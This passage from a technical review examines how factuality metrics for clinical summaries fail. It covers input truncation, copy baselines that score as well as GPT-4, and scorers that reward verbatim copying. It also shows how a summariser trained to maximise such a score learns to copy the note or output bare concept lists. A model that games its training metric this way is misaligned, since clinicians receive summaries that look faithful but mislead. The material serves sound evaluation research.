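FactKB's extra training adds general knowledge, which can't establish what happened to a particular patient. *CuraView* (2026), a system for checking discharge summaries, looks only for contradictions with the patient's record, because the record provides direct evidence. Medical facts could help a scorer accept the inferences in Summary A, but they would not show whether the woman takes 2 mg or 20 mg. A scorer that has learned that 5 mg is a common dose might even rate a wrong "5 mg" above the correct "2 mg".

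Clinical notes are also written differently from news. "Denies chest pain, SOB" has no subject, and "Foley removed" has no complete verb. BBC articles, which some scorers are trained on, contain few sentences like these. Discussing their own results, Gao and colleagues warn that factuality models may be weak at recognising information about patients because their training text differs so much from clinical text.

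Training on medical examples doesn't remove the problem. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) cites evidence that NLI models get worse when the type of text changes, and that clinical NLI datasets contain artifacts, which are patterns in the wording that let a model find the right answer without comparing the two texts. The paper also warns that entailment and factual support are not the same, so even a good NLI score may not answer a clinician's question.

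On the nursing notes, FactKB gave BART and GPT-4 almost the same score (0.78 and 0.77), although their UMLS-FDR differed fivefold. If GPT-4's high FDR comes mostly from correct rewording, the similar FactKB scores are accurate. But FactKB may be unable to detect errors in nursing notes, and the study did not count actual errors, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

In the news examples in its paper, FactKB scores every summary close to 0 or 1. If it had done the same with the nursing notes, a mean of 0.78 would come with a standard deviation of about 0.41. Gao and colleagues report 0.16 for BART and 0.17 for GPT-4. If those figures describe the variation from note to note, as seems likely, FactKB gave many summaries a middling score. This suggests that it was less sure about nursing notes than about news, probably because the notes fall outside what it has learned.

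A single score also doesn't show where the error is. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that it matters less for comparing systems than for correcting text. A doctor who sees 0.31 beside a draft has to reread all of it. FactKB accepts text of any length up to its limit, so it can score each sentence separately, which would narrow the search, but its published accuracy is for whole summaries.

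Consistency scorers are not designed to find omissions. A summary that said only "Hip fracture" would be consistent with the example note. Larger models have the same weakness when they judge a note as a whole. Fox and colleagues tested eight LLM judge designs on pairs of visit notes that were identical apart from one planted error. The judges scored the flawed note below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% (chance level) to 63% when it was a missing fact.

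### How much of the note the scorer receives

RoBERTa can process 512 tokens at a time. A pair of texts needs four marker tokens (Hugging Face, *Transformers documentation*), which leaves 508 for the summary and the note together. If a 300-token summary comes from a 600-token note and the program shortens only the note, 208 tokens of the note remain, or about 35%.

The sample code on the *FactKB* (2023) GitHub page instead uses a general truncation setting, which removes tokens one at a time from whichever text is longer, according to Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation*. In this example, it would cut both texts to 254 tokens. The model would receive 42% of the note and 85% of the summary, and an error in the last 46 tokens of the summary could not affect the score.

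| Note (tokens) | Summary (tokens) | Part of the note the model receives | Part of the summary the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 300 (100%) | 150 (100%) |
| 600 | 300 | 254 (42%) | 254 (85%) |
| 800 | 400 | 254 (32%) | 254 (64%) |
| 18,400 | 207 | 301 (1.6%) | 207 (100%) |

The last row uses the average length of the record for a hospital stay in the study by Adams and colleagues. At that length, the score depends only on the first 1.6% of the record, but the program still returns a normal-looking number between 0 and 1.

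Truncation can also change the ranking of two systems. It removes the end of the note, so a summary of the whole note loses the evidence for its later statements, while a summary of only the opening lines loses none. In Gao and colleagues' artificial example, BART covered only the first half of the note. GPT-4's summaries averaged 53.6% of the length of the note, so a typical summary and its note fit within the input limit only if the note has fewer than about 330 tokens. The notes in that study had up to 800. If the researchers ran the sample code unchanged, truncation may have favored BART.

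The simplest precaution is to count the tokens in each pair before scoring and report how many pairs exceed the limit. For longer notes, a user can apply AlignScore's method, which divides the source into chunks, scores each summary sentence against every chunk and keeps the highest score. However, every extra chunk is another chance for an unsupported sentence to get a high score by mistake. An 18,400-token record has at least 53 chunks of 350 tokens. If each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly supporting a sentence, the chance of at least one doing so would be 66%. Taking the highest score also ignores dates, so it can miss timing errors, as concept matching does. Selecting a few relevant passages first avoids some of these problems, and *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) reports better agreement with clinicians when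 the passages are short.

### Tests on clinical summaries

*Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Amazon, provides the most direct test of general-purpose scorers on clinical text. It builds two datasets from ACI-BENCH, which pairs the transcript of each consultation with a clinical note.

For the first, the researchers left the note alone and changed the source transcript. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the individual facts in the note, and the researchers selected N of them. "Patient is a 35-year-old male with hypertension", for example, contains three facts. The model then rewrote the transcript to leave out the chosen facts. If the edited transcript no longer mentions knee pain, the "knee pain" in the note becomes a hallucination, so the researchers know how many hallucinations they have created. Medical scribes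 checked the 570 edited transcripts and corrected 428 lines, or about 0.75 per transcript.

The second dataset contains naturally occurring errors. Four LLMs of different sizes summarised the visits using simple, medium and complex prompts. Scribes labelled every statement as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or free of factual error, and the researchers added up the counts for the first three categories.

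A good scorer should give steadily worse scores as the number of errors rises. BN and colleagues measured this with the absolute value of Pearson's correlation. For comparison, they ran the same methods on XSum, a set of BBC news summaries. The table shows selected results. "High severity" covers every type of error except those about age and sex.

| Method | Removed facts | Natural errors | Natural errors, high severity | XSum news |
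|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| FactCC | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| SummaC, highest-score version | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| QuestEval | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| FENICE (extracts claims, then applies NLI) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| LLM counts unsupported facts in one step | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
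| LLM lists the facts in both texts, then compares them | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

None of the ready-made learned scorers did better than ROUGE-1 on natural errors. Most of these correlations have an uncertainty of about 0.05, so values such as 0.01 and 0.06 are hard to distinguish from zero. AlignScore's correlation was 0.28 on news and 0.06 on natural clinical errors, which is consistent with the type of text being the main obstacle.

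FENICE had the highest correlation of any method when the researchers deliberately removed facts from the conversation, but almost none with errors that the LLMs had made themselves. Removing every mention of a fact leaves the note with a statement about something that never comes up in the conversation. Natural errors can be subtler, such as a misread remark or an inference that goes slightly too far. Validating a scorer only on planted errors may therefore badly overestimate its performance.

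Several features of the study probably make the ready-made scorers look worse than they are. The target is the number of errors, while scorers such as AlignScore return an average over sentences. A perfect averaging scorer would give 0.93 to a 40-sentence summary with three errors and 0.80 to a 10-sentence summary with two, so it would rank them in the opposite order from the error count. Fox and colleagues' audit of ACI-BENCH also showed that the starting notes were not error-free, so a note with N = 0 may already contain unsupported statements. Ignoring the sign of the correlation, however, makes scorers look better, because it gives them credit for correlations in the wrong direction.

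The researchers developed the best methods in the table themselves, using the first dataset to help design them. The LLM that edited the transcripts also ran the checks and wrote some of the summaries in the second dataset. Even so, these methods' highest correlation on natural errors was 0.37, from a version that matches facts using BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers. That leaves most of the variation in the number of errors unexplained. The researchers did not test FactKB, but its design resembles FactCC's and both were trained on news, so there is no strong reason to expect it to do much better.

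These weaknesses matter because researchers use the scorers to rank systems. *uMedSum* (Nagar, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of summarising radiology reports, patients' questions and visit notes, using SummaC, QuestEval and an entailment score alongside ROUGE and BERTScore. The researchers' own system splits a draft into small statements, uses an NLI model to delete those the source doesn't seem to support, then adds important source sentences that the draft missed. They report an average gain of 11.8% over an earlier GPT-4 method on the three scores that need no reference summary.

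Part of that gain comes from the design, because an entailment score tends to rise when another entailment model has already deleted the statements it rejects, and any such model easily accepts a sentence copied from the source. The preferences of the doctors in the study are better evidence. They preferred the new system's summaries six times as often as the earlier method's in difficult cases, and had no preference in straightforward ones.

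### Cost, repeatability and thresholds

Learned scorers have practical advantages. FactKB's weights are a single 499 MB file, which Feng posted on Hugging Face under the name bunsenfeng. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so no patient data has to leave the building. FactKB needs no preparation of the text, whereas QAGS, a question-answering scorer, has to extract answers, generate questions, answer them and compare the results. Training was also quick by current standards. On the researchers' cluster of 16 graphics processors, the extra pretraining on facts took about an hour and a half and the training on FactCollect about half an hour. A hospital with enough labelled summaries of its own could repeat the second step with them.

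Given the same weights, settings and input, a scorer like FactKB returns the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Most LLM judges do not. *CARE* queries GPT-5-mini five times about each sentence and averages the answers, so checking a visit note of about 27 sentences for hallucinations takes about 135 queries. All five answers agreed for only 63% to 90% of sentences, depending on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that judges are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and unreliable at finding hallucinations in clinical summaries, where some agree with experts less well than BERTScore does. A repeatable scorer can still be consistently wrong, but when its score changes between two versions of a summariser, the user knows that the summaries caused the change.

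Learned scorers also process whole sentences, so their input includes all five errors in Summary B, whereas UMLS-FDR's does not. They may still fail to penalize some of these errors. Changing the dose in a few summaries and comparing the scores shows whether a scorer responds to a wrong dose.

A user who wants to flag doubtful sentences for a clinician then has to choose a threshold, and 0.5 has no special status on clinical text. *CARE* sets the threshold from local examples. The user takes n documents in which somebody has labelled the hallucinated sentences and tries thresholds from low to high. At each one, the program flags every summary sentence that scores at or below the threshold and calculates R, the share of documents with at least one hallucinated sentence that it failed to flag. The user keeps the lowest threshold for which

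(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable risk of a missed hallucination. With 100 documents and α set to 15%, R can be at most 14%, because 15 misses would give 16/101, or 15.8%. The guarantee is an average over documents like the ones in the sample. It doesn't cover a particular patient, or a ward whose notes look different.

With GPT-5-mini as the scorer and α at 15%, the method flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences across five summarisation tasks and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinated ones. A larger model, GPT-5, supplied the labels, but on 46 documents that clinicians had also annotated, the method flagged 88% of the sentences the clinicians considered hallucinated. Scorers that run locally, including AlignScore and an NLI model, needed more flags to reach the same target.

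Calibration keeps the risk of a missed error at the chosen level whichever scorer is used, but a weaker scorer has to flag more correct sentences to do so, which takes more of the clinician's time. The number of flags is therefore a fairer measure of a weak scorer than its accuracy. A hospital that cannot send notes to an outside company might accept the extra review. It can estimate how much there would be by calibrating two or three scorers on the same labelled notes and counting the flags from each.

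## How copying the source note raises the scores

Summary C, the verbatim copy of the example note, gets the best possible score on UMLS-Recall and UMLS-FDR, and most learned scorers would rate it highly too. A system that copies a lot can therefore look more faithful than one that rewrites the note accurately. Copying also accounts for part of the agreement between some metrics and clinicians.

### Scores for full and partial copies

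If the summary is identical to the note, the extractor finds the same concepts in both. S then equals N, and

UMLS-Recall = |N ∩ N| / |N| = 100%

UMLS-FDR = |N \ N| / |N| = 0%.

This holds even if the extractor is poor, because it makes the same mistakes in both texts. The exception is an extractor based on a language model, which may return different concepts on two runs over the same text.

Copying part of the note also gives an FDR of 0%, because every concept in the extract is in the note. Recall is the share of the note's concepts that the copied sentences contain. The example note has six sentences and nine concepts, and each concept appears in only one sentence. Across the 20 possible three-sentence extracts, recall ranges from 33% to 67% and averages exactly 50%.

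Copying scores even higher on long records, because the same findings appear in them many times. Suppose a concept appears in k sentences and a program copies a random half of the record's sentences. The chance that it copies at least one mention is about 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 50% for one mention, 75% for two and 97% for five. If clinicians had pasted every finding into five notes, a random half of the record would have a recall of about 97% and an FDR of 0%.

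Gao and colleagues ran two copying methods on nursing notes, and the results roughly matched this arithmetic. For both methods, recall was within seven points of the share of the note copied, and FDR was below 0.5%. FDR was not zero, possibly because cutting a phrase in the middle can leave a different term, as when "chest pain" becomes "chest".

Learned scorers favour copied text because a sentence entails itself, and because a model can easily predict a word when the same passage is in its input. FactKB rated both sets of extracts above every system that wrote its own text. The high scores are mostly accurate, since a sentence copied from a single short note is rarely false, but they don't measure whether an extract is worth reading.

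### A transcript submitted as the note

Comparison with a reference summary should discourage copying, because the unwanted concepts lower precision. Suppose a copied source contains every concept in the reference. Its recall is 1 and its precision is |R| / |N|, so

F1 = 2|R| / (|R| + |N|).

The copy's F1 is 0.67 if the clinician kept half of the source's concepts, 0.50 if a third, and 0.18 if a tenth. Reference-based scores therefore penalise copying heavily when the source is a whole hospital record, but only mildly when it is a short consultation.

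Yim and colleagues tested this on ACI-BENCH by submitting the raw transcript of each visit as if it were the note. They also tried copying only parts of the transcript. The table gives MEDCON, their reference-based concept score, for three test sets of 40 visits each. For the first set, it also gives ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words.

| What was scored | MEDCON, test 1 | MEDCON, test 2 | MEDCON, test 3 | ROUGE-1, test 1 |
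|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's note | 57.78 | 55.04 | 54.98 | 51.76 |
| Note by Text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model | 57.16 | 55.92 | 54.93 | 47.07 |
| The whole transcript | 55.65 | 55.38 | 56.31 | 32.84 |
| Note by the best fine-tuned BART | 48.23 | 48.12 | 47.56 | 53.46 |
| The doctor's first two and last ten turns | 47.79 | 50.12 | 45.42 | 35.88 |
| Another patient's note, from the most similar visit | 33.30 | 35.67 | 38.99 | 43.87 |
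| The longest turn by either speaker | 32.37 | 34.30 | 29.30 | 27.84 |

On the first test set, the transcript came within about two points of GPT-4 and beat the best fine-tuned BART by more than seven. It then beat GPT-4 on the second set and every model on the third. Over all 120 visits it averaged 55.8, against 55.9 for GPT-4. A dozen of the doctor's turns, copied without change, did as well as the best BART. (One sentence in the paper gives the copied transcript a MEDCON of 33.30, but that figure belongs to the note from another patient.)

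If the transcripts contained every concept in the clinicians' notes, an F1 of 55.65 would mean they had about 2.6 times as many concepts as the notes. Yim and colleagues report only the F1, so the actual precision and recall are unknown. GPT-4 could have reached a similar F1 with much higher precision and lower recall, which would make its notes far more useful than the transcripts.

ROUGE-1 does separate the transcript from GPT-4. The transcript scored 19 points lower because patients and doctors don't talk the way clinicians write. But the other patient's note scored 11 points above the transcript, because notes share headings and stock phrases. Each score can be inflated by a simple strategy, and reporting both scores for both baselines makes this visible.

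A copied transcript would probably score lower outside this dataset. Yim and colleagues removed statements that the conversation didn't support, such as invented vital signs, from the reference notes. They then compared 20 of the dataset's visits with 163 real family medicine visits. The transcript supported 95% of the sentences in the dataset's notes but 84% of those in the real ones, which would tend to lower recall. Clinicians used 49% of the transcript's sentences in the dataset's visits but 34% in the real ones, which would tend to lower precision.

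### Copying and clinicians' judgements of hospital courses

Adams and colleagues measured how far copying explains the agreement between faithfulness metrics and clinicians. They trained a summariser called LED, which can read up to 16,384 tokens, on about 82,000 admissions to a New York hospital. They then used it to write hospital-course summaries for 29 admissions of patients with HIV, who often have several other illnesses and complicated stays. The summaries contained 245 sentences and drew on 703 notes.

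The researchers marked the "summary elements" in each sentence, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a follow-up plan. Each summary had about 27. The six clinicians, with 25 years of practice between them, found errors in 18% of these elements.

For each sentence, the researchers calculated the share of its elements that had an error, then correlated that share with each metric's score. A positive correlation means that better scores go with fewer errors. They also tested coverage, the share of the summary's words that come from the source, which is measured without regard to meaning.

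| Measure | Correlation with clinicians' error rate |
|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.539 |
| CTC | 0.507 |
| BERTScore | 0.482 |
| Coverage | 0.457 |
| Entailment (SummaC) | 0.453 |

Coverage did as well as the entailment model, which was trained on human judgements of news summaries. BARTScore did somewhat better. Based on the squared correlations, coverage accounts for 21% of the variation in error rates and BARTScore for 29%.

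Coverage helps detect invented items because they usually introduce words that are not in the notes. Its correlation was 0.39 with the share of elements that were not in the notes, 0.25 with incorrect details, and effectively zero (0.02) with missing details. A sentence made entirely of copied words can still mislead the reader by leaving out a fact.

#### Training the scorers on clinical text

The scorers did worse with exposure to clinical language, although the researchers had expected them to improve. The average correlation for BARTScore, CTC and an entailment scorer was 0.501 for the ready-made versions, 0.478 for versions trained on clinical text, and 0.468 for versions whose underlying model had also been pretrained on medical text. For entailment, the researchers used a single medical model for both clinical versions.

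Their explanation is that the ready-made scorers respond strongly to copying, and the summaries in the test contained a lot of it. LED's summaries had a coverage of 0.95 and a density of 39.1, compared with 0.88 and 12.0 for the clinicians' summaries. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of the copied passages, divided by the number of words in the summary. Dividing density by coverage gives the typical length of the passage that a copied word belongs to, about 41 words for LED and 14 for the clinicians. One sentence in the paper describes the clinicians' summaries as more extractive, but the paper's figures and the rest of its argument show the reverse.

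The clinical versions of BARTScore relied less on copying because they had learned from the clinicians' summaries, which reword more. That put them at a disadvantage on LED's summaries as a whole. On the quarter of sentences with the least copying, however, their correlations with the clinicians were 0.42 and 0.43, compared with 0.30 for the ready-made version. That quarter has only about 61 sentences, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but its direction fits the explanation. On the same sentences, coverage lost more of its correlation with the clinicians than any version of BARTScore did.

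These results come from one system at one hospital, and that system copied far more than a current LLM is likely to. If a summariser rewrites almost everything, coverage can detect little. In the later test by BN and colleagues on LLM-written notes, word overlap was a poor guide to natural errors.

#### Short passages instead of the whole record

The same data show how much of the source a scorer should receive. Adams and colleagues ran 42 versions of their metrics with different selections from the notes.

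| Source text for each summary sentence | Average number of source sentences | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences added only while they increase word overlap | 1.1 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Five sentences with the most word overlap | 5.0 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Best-matching section of a note | 13.2 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| All sentences that share a UMLS concept | 15.3 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
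| Full source, up to the scorer's limit | 921 before shortening | 0.09 | −0.17 |

With the full source, the metrics were on average almost useless, and at least one gave better scores to worse sentences. Scoring summary sentences separately also helped, raising BARTScore's correlation to 0.516 from 0.438 when it processed the whole summary at once.

When passages are chosen by word overlap, a copied sentence is always matched with its original, so the scorer compares the sentence with itself and marks it as supported. If the original was out of date, the selected passages may not include the note that corrects it. Adams and colleagues make this point about laboratory results, where the scorer needs the whole series of values to detect that the summary reports an old one.

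### How copied text misleads

LED's advice that a gravely ill patient should rest, mentioned earlier, was copied word for word from the line "Rest - as per assessment" in the source note. The clinician marked it as a critical error, but its coverage is 100%. Its FDR is 0% because any concepts in it are also in the source, and an entailment model given the original line should accept it.

In another summary, the patient is on day 2 of 9 of treatment for pneumonia. That was presumably true when someone wrote it, but a doctor who reads it after discharge can't tell when day 2 was. The clinicians labelled this a missing detail, a kind of error that coverage doesn't detect.

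Copying also carries over mistakes in the source. In one ACI-BENCH consultation, the doctor first mentions pain in the right knee and the patient replies that it is the left. Of the models whose notes Yim and colleagues examined, only GPT-4 picked up the correction. Two versions of BART and one of LED wrote "right knee pain". The extractor identified the right knee as a concept in the transcript, so a source-based score would count the wrong side as supported. Comparing the generated note with the clinician's, which says left, would reveal the error.

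Speech recognition adds its own errors. Yim and colleagues give the example of hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, which the software transcribed as "high flow nephrosis". A summariser that copied the phrase would lose no points when checked against the faulty transcript, while one that worked out the right word would appear to have invented a diagnosis. The researchers also ran a BART model on machine and human transcripts of the same visits and saw no consistent difference in its scores. They warn that their metrics weight every fact equally, so a few clinically important errors could go unnoticed.

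An extract can mislead even when the source is correct and current. Suppose a note says, "Heparin started Monday. Stopped Tuesday after bleeding." A summary that copies only the first sentence has an FDR of 0% and would pass most consistency scorers, but it implies that the patient is still taking an anticoagulant that was stopped after bleeding. Recall drops only slightly because the summary misses just one concept, bleeding.

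Copying an old error into later notes makes it look well supported. If a clinician records a penicillin allergy by mistake and colleagues paste it into ten later notes, a scorer that searches for support finds eleven matching passages, against a single note that withdraws the allergy. A scorer that counted supporting passages, or kept only the closest one, would rate the false allergy as supported.

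### Measuring and controlling for copying

The simplest precaution is to report length, coverage and density next to every faithfulness score. The table lists them for the four summaries of the 23-word example note, computed over words and ignoring punctuation and capitals.

| Summary | Words | Length (% of note) | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (accurate, brief) | 11 | 48% | 0.55 | 0.9 |
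| B (five wrong statements) | 20 | 87% | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| C (verbatim copy) | 23 | 100% | 1.00 | 23.0 |
| D (accurate, abbreviations spelled out) | 15 | 65% | 0.73 | 3.0 |

Summary D, for example, copies passages of 2, 1, 2 and 6 words ("hip fracture", "no", "chest pain" and the line about warfarin and INR). Its coverage is 11/15 and its density is (4 + 1 + 4 + 36)/15. Summary C stands out clearly by its density. Coverage does not separate good summaries from bad ones, because B, which contains a tenfold overdose, scores higher than the accurate summaries A and D. Coverage and density describe how a system writes and do not measure quality.

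Copy baselines are almost as easy to run, since each takes a few lines of code. For a source-based score, the baselines are the opening of each note, cut to the average length of the system's summaries, and a TextRank summary of the same length. If the system's recall is no higher than theirs, it has not selected concepts any better than a program that only copies text. For a reference-based score, the baselines are the whole source note and a reference written for another patient.

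#### Checking whether a metric depends on copying

Adams and colleagues recommend always reporting how strongly a metric correlates with extractiveness. A metric that correlates strongly with it may match clinicians' judgments of one system's summaries but not those of a system that rewords more.

A partial correlation takes this a step further by estimating how well a metric agrees with clinicians once coverage is held constant. If r is the metric's correlation with the clinicians, c is coverage's correlation with the clinicians, and m is the metric's correlation with coverage, the partial correlation is

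(r − m × c) / √((1 − m²)(1 − c²)).

For BARTScore, r is 0.539 and c is 0.457. If m were, for illustration, 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.37. A good part of BARTScore's agreement with the clinicians would then remain after removing the effect of copying, though less than the original 0.539. Anyone with human ratings can do this calculation and also repeat the ordinary correlation on the quarter of sentences with the lowest coverage.

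#### Adding coverage to a metric

Adams and colleagues also tried using coverage as an ingredient. They put a metric's score f and the coverage on comparable scales and averaged them:

g = ½ × [(f − mean of f) / σ_f² + (coverage − its mean) / σ_cov²],

where σ is the standard deviation. The usual method divides by σ, which gives the two parts equal weight. Dividing by σ², as the paper's formula does, gives more weight to whichever part varies less, so anyone reusing the formula should decide which they want.

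Adding coverage raised the average correlation of the ready-made scorers from 0.501 to 0.529, and those of the clinical versions from 0.478 to 0.535 and from 0.468 to 0.532. The clinical versions gained more because they had depended less on copying, so coverage added information they lacked.

The researchers then built a single scorer from several metrics that agreed well with the clinicians and correlated relatively weakly with coverage. They used LED to summarize 2,700 more admissions, scored every sentence with each chosen metric, averaged the scores, and trained a medical version of RoBERTa to predict the average. This "distilled" metric had a correlation of 0.564, or 0.573 with coverage added. The best single metric reached 0.547 with coverage added.

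That last difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.081). The researchers also used the clinicians' labels both to help choose the metrics in the mixture and to test it, which tends to inflate its score. The same caution applies to their highest figure, 0.583, which was the best of 255 combinations.

Coverage is reasonable to include in a score for finding doubtful sentences in one system's output, but it is a poor choice for comparing systems because it favors the one that copies more. Summary C would do better on the combined score than on the original metric.

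#### Penalising length during training

Gao and colleagues tackled copying inside the summariser. QGSumm's training rewards summaries that preserve a classifier's predictions about the patient. The full note would do that best, so they added a penalty for length. For a batch of K notes,

loss = (1/K) × Σ CE(R(Nᵢ), R(Sᵢ)) × (1 + λ × e^(α − 0.5)),

where R is the classifier, CE is the cross-entropy between its two predictions, and α is the total length of the summaries divided by the total length of the notes. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1. Up to 0.5, a larger λ made the summaries more concise. Beyond that, the summaries lost medical concepts and the predictions got worse, so they settled on 0.5.

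With λ at 0.5, the multiplier is 1.39 when the summaries are a quarter as long as the notes, 1.50 at half the length and 1.82 for a full copy. When the two predictions are identical, their cross-entropy equals the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain the classifier is. The penalty works only because this value is not zero. A loss based only on the difference between the predictions would be zero for a copy, so multiplying it would add no penalty.

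Because of the length penalty, a shorter summary can match a copy's loss despite a fairly large prediction error, as a simplified example with one prediction shows. Suppose the classifier reads the note and gives a 10% chance of readmission. A copy of the note then has a cross-entropy of 0.325, which the penalty multiplies by 1.82 to give a loss of 0.59. A summary 48.2% as long as the note, QGSumm's average, has a multiplier of 1.49, so it could move the predicted chance from 10% to 25% and still have the same loss.

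The formula penalises length regardless of wording, so an extract of half the note gets the same multiplier as a rewritten summary of the same length. Because α covers the whole batch, short summaries can also mask a few copied notes. A user who wants less copying has to measure coverage or density as well.

### When a score becomes a training target

A metric that works tolerably well for evaluation can fail when a system is trained to maximise it, because training pushes the system toward whatever text scores best. For UMLS-Recall minus UMLS-FDR, a verbatim copy of the source note scores 100%, the maximum.

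A length penalty alone doesn't solve the copying problem. Suppose the reward is recall − FDR − γ × length, where length is the summary's share of the note's words and γ is the weight of the penalty. If concepts are evenly spread through the note, copying a fraction *a* of it gives a reward of *a* − γ*a*. The best policy is then to copy the whole note when γ is below 1 and to write nothing when γ is above 1.

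Concepts are spread unevenly through real notes, so copying raises the reward more for sentences that pack many concepts into few words. In the example note, copying a sentence raises the reward if its share of the concepts, divided by its share of the words, is greater than γ.

| Sentence | Share of concepts | Share of words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72F with hip fracture. | 11% | 17% | 0.64 |
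| Denies chest pain, SOB. | 22% | 17% | 1.28 |
| No fever overnight. | 11% | 13% | 0.85 |
| Warfarin 2 mg daily, INR 2.6. | 22% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Pain controlled with Tylenol. | 22% | 17% | 1.28 |
| Foley removed. | 11% | 9% | 1.28 |

With γ at 1, the highest-scoring extract is "Denies chest pain, SOB. Pain controlled with Tylenol. Foley removed." It leaves out the fracture and the anticoagulant. The dose and the INR value count against the warfarin sentence because they add words but no concepts.

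A summariser that can write freely could get an even higher reward with a bare list: "hip fracture, chest pain, SOB, fever, warfarin, INR, pain, Tylenol, Foley". The list has 11 words, a recall of 100% and an FDR of 0%, so its reward is 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the extract. However, a reader can't tell from the list whether the patient has any of the symptoms.

Learned consistency scores ignore omissions, so when a system is optimized for them, its safest output is a very short statement that is certain to be true. Combining such a score with recall penalizes that output, but a full copy of the source note does well on both.

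A reference-based target makes copying less rewarding. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, for example, trains a radiology summariser with a reward for agreeing with the reference on a fixed set of findings, alongside a ROUGE reward. But the ACI-BENCH results suggest that MEDCON alone would be a weak safeguard against copying on short consultations, since submitting the transcript as the note scores as high as GPT-4's notes.

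#### Training on preferences instead of a score

Another approach is to train on pairs of better and worse summaries and use the concept score only for evaluation. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this with discharge instructions from MIMIC-III in *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*. They gave ChatGPT a clinical note and its reference summary and told it to make the summary worse by adding unnecessary material from the note and removing material the reader needed.

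They then trained GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, both old models now, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a note x, a reference summary y₊ and a spoiled summary y₋, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))]).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a summary, π₀ is the probability from the starting model, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model favours the reference more strongly over the spoiled version. The loss doesn't include a concept score, so the model can't learn to exploit one directly.

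The researchers compared DPO with ordinary training on the reference summaries, using 5,000 examples for training and 128 for testing. GPT-4 rated the factuality of the results, and medical students ranked the four systems by factuality.

| System | UMLS-F1 | GPT-4's factuality rating | Average human rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary training | 20.76 | 5.085 | 3.078 |
| GPT-2, DPO | 22.91 | 5.492 | 2.578 |
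| LLaMA-2, ordinary training | 20.16 | 6.351 | 2.242 |
| LLaMA-2, DPO | 22.05 | 6.648 | 2.085 |

All three measures improved with DPO for both models, which is better evidence than a rise in a score the models were trained to maximise. But GPT-2 with DPO had the highest UMLS-F1, while the students ranked it third, behind both versions of LLaMA-2. The order from GPT-4's ratings matched the students' ranking.

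The material added to the spoiled summaries came from the note itself, so it would not have raised UMLS-FDR and would often have raised UMLS-Recall. Training on these source-based scores would have encouraged the padding that DPO trained the models to avoid.

The quality of the pairs is less certain. Two medical students labelled a sample of the edits, but their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.38). In the breakdown by type of edit, 39% were harmful omissions, and the students judged none of the additions to be hallucinations, so DPO probably taught the models more about what to include than about avoiding hallucinations.

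#### Watching the other scores

In QGSumm, the choice of training target also affected scores that were not part of the target. Gao and colleagues trained one version only to preserve the readmission prediction and another only to preserve the prediction of the patient's conditions. As expected, each did better at its own task. F1 for readmitted patients was 18.2 for the readmission version and 13.4 for the conditions version, while F1 for the patients' conditions was 23.9 and 25.6, respectively. But UMLS-FDR was 22.7% for the readmission version and 36.2% for the conditions version, although their recall was almost the same.

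The target also affects how to read QGSumm's lead over TextRank, which appeared only on those same predictions. Gao and colleagues point out that QGSumm never saw the correct answers, so its lead does not come from leaked labels. But training was designed to preserve the quantity being measured, so the lead is weaker evidence of the summaries' general quality than a result on an independent measure would be.

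Anyone who trains on a metric should therefore keep at least one different kind of score out of training, along with some summaries for clinicians to rate. Recording length, coverage and density at each stage of training is also worthwhile. If the target score and density rise together, the system may only be learning to copy. Comparing its summaries with extracts of the same length will show how much of the gain was possible without any training.

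## Checking a summary claim by claim

A clinician checking a summary by hand looks for each statement in the record. Much of the research published in 2025 and 2026 uses language models for this. One model splits the summary into atomic claims, which are short statements of a single fact. Software then searches the record for passages relevant to each claim, and a model acting as judge decides whether they support it. A doctor can use these verdicts to find wrong statements, and the summary's score is calculated from them.

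*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks hospital-course summaries this way. It splits the summary into claims and the patient's notes into facts, and stores each fact with the date and type of its note. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 facts similar to it in meaning or wording. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then labels the claim "Supported", "Not Supported" (contradicted or only partly right) or "Not Addressed" (absent from the record).

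In the paper's example, the system split a summary about a man with an infected bile duct into 30 claims and accepted 27. It found no mention in the record of the vomiting that the summary reported. It also rejected the claim that doctors had intubated him (put a breathing tube in his windpipe) because of worsening septic shock, since according to the notes they did it for a procedure. A concept score would accept that claim if the record mentioned both intubation and septic shock.

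### Fact precision and fact recall

Let C be the list of claims from the summary, d the source note and S the note's sentences. [d ⊨ c] is 1 if the note entails claim c, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

fact precision = (1/|C|) × Σ [d ⊨ c], summed over the claims c in C

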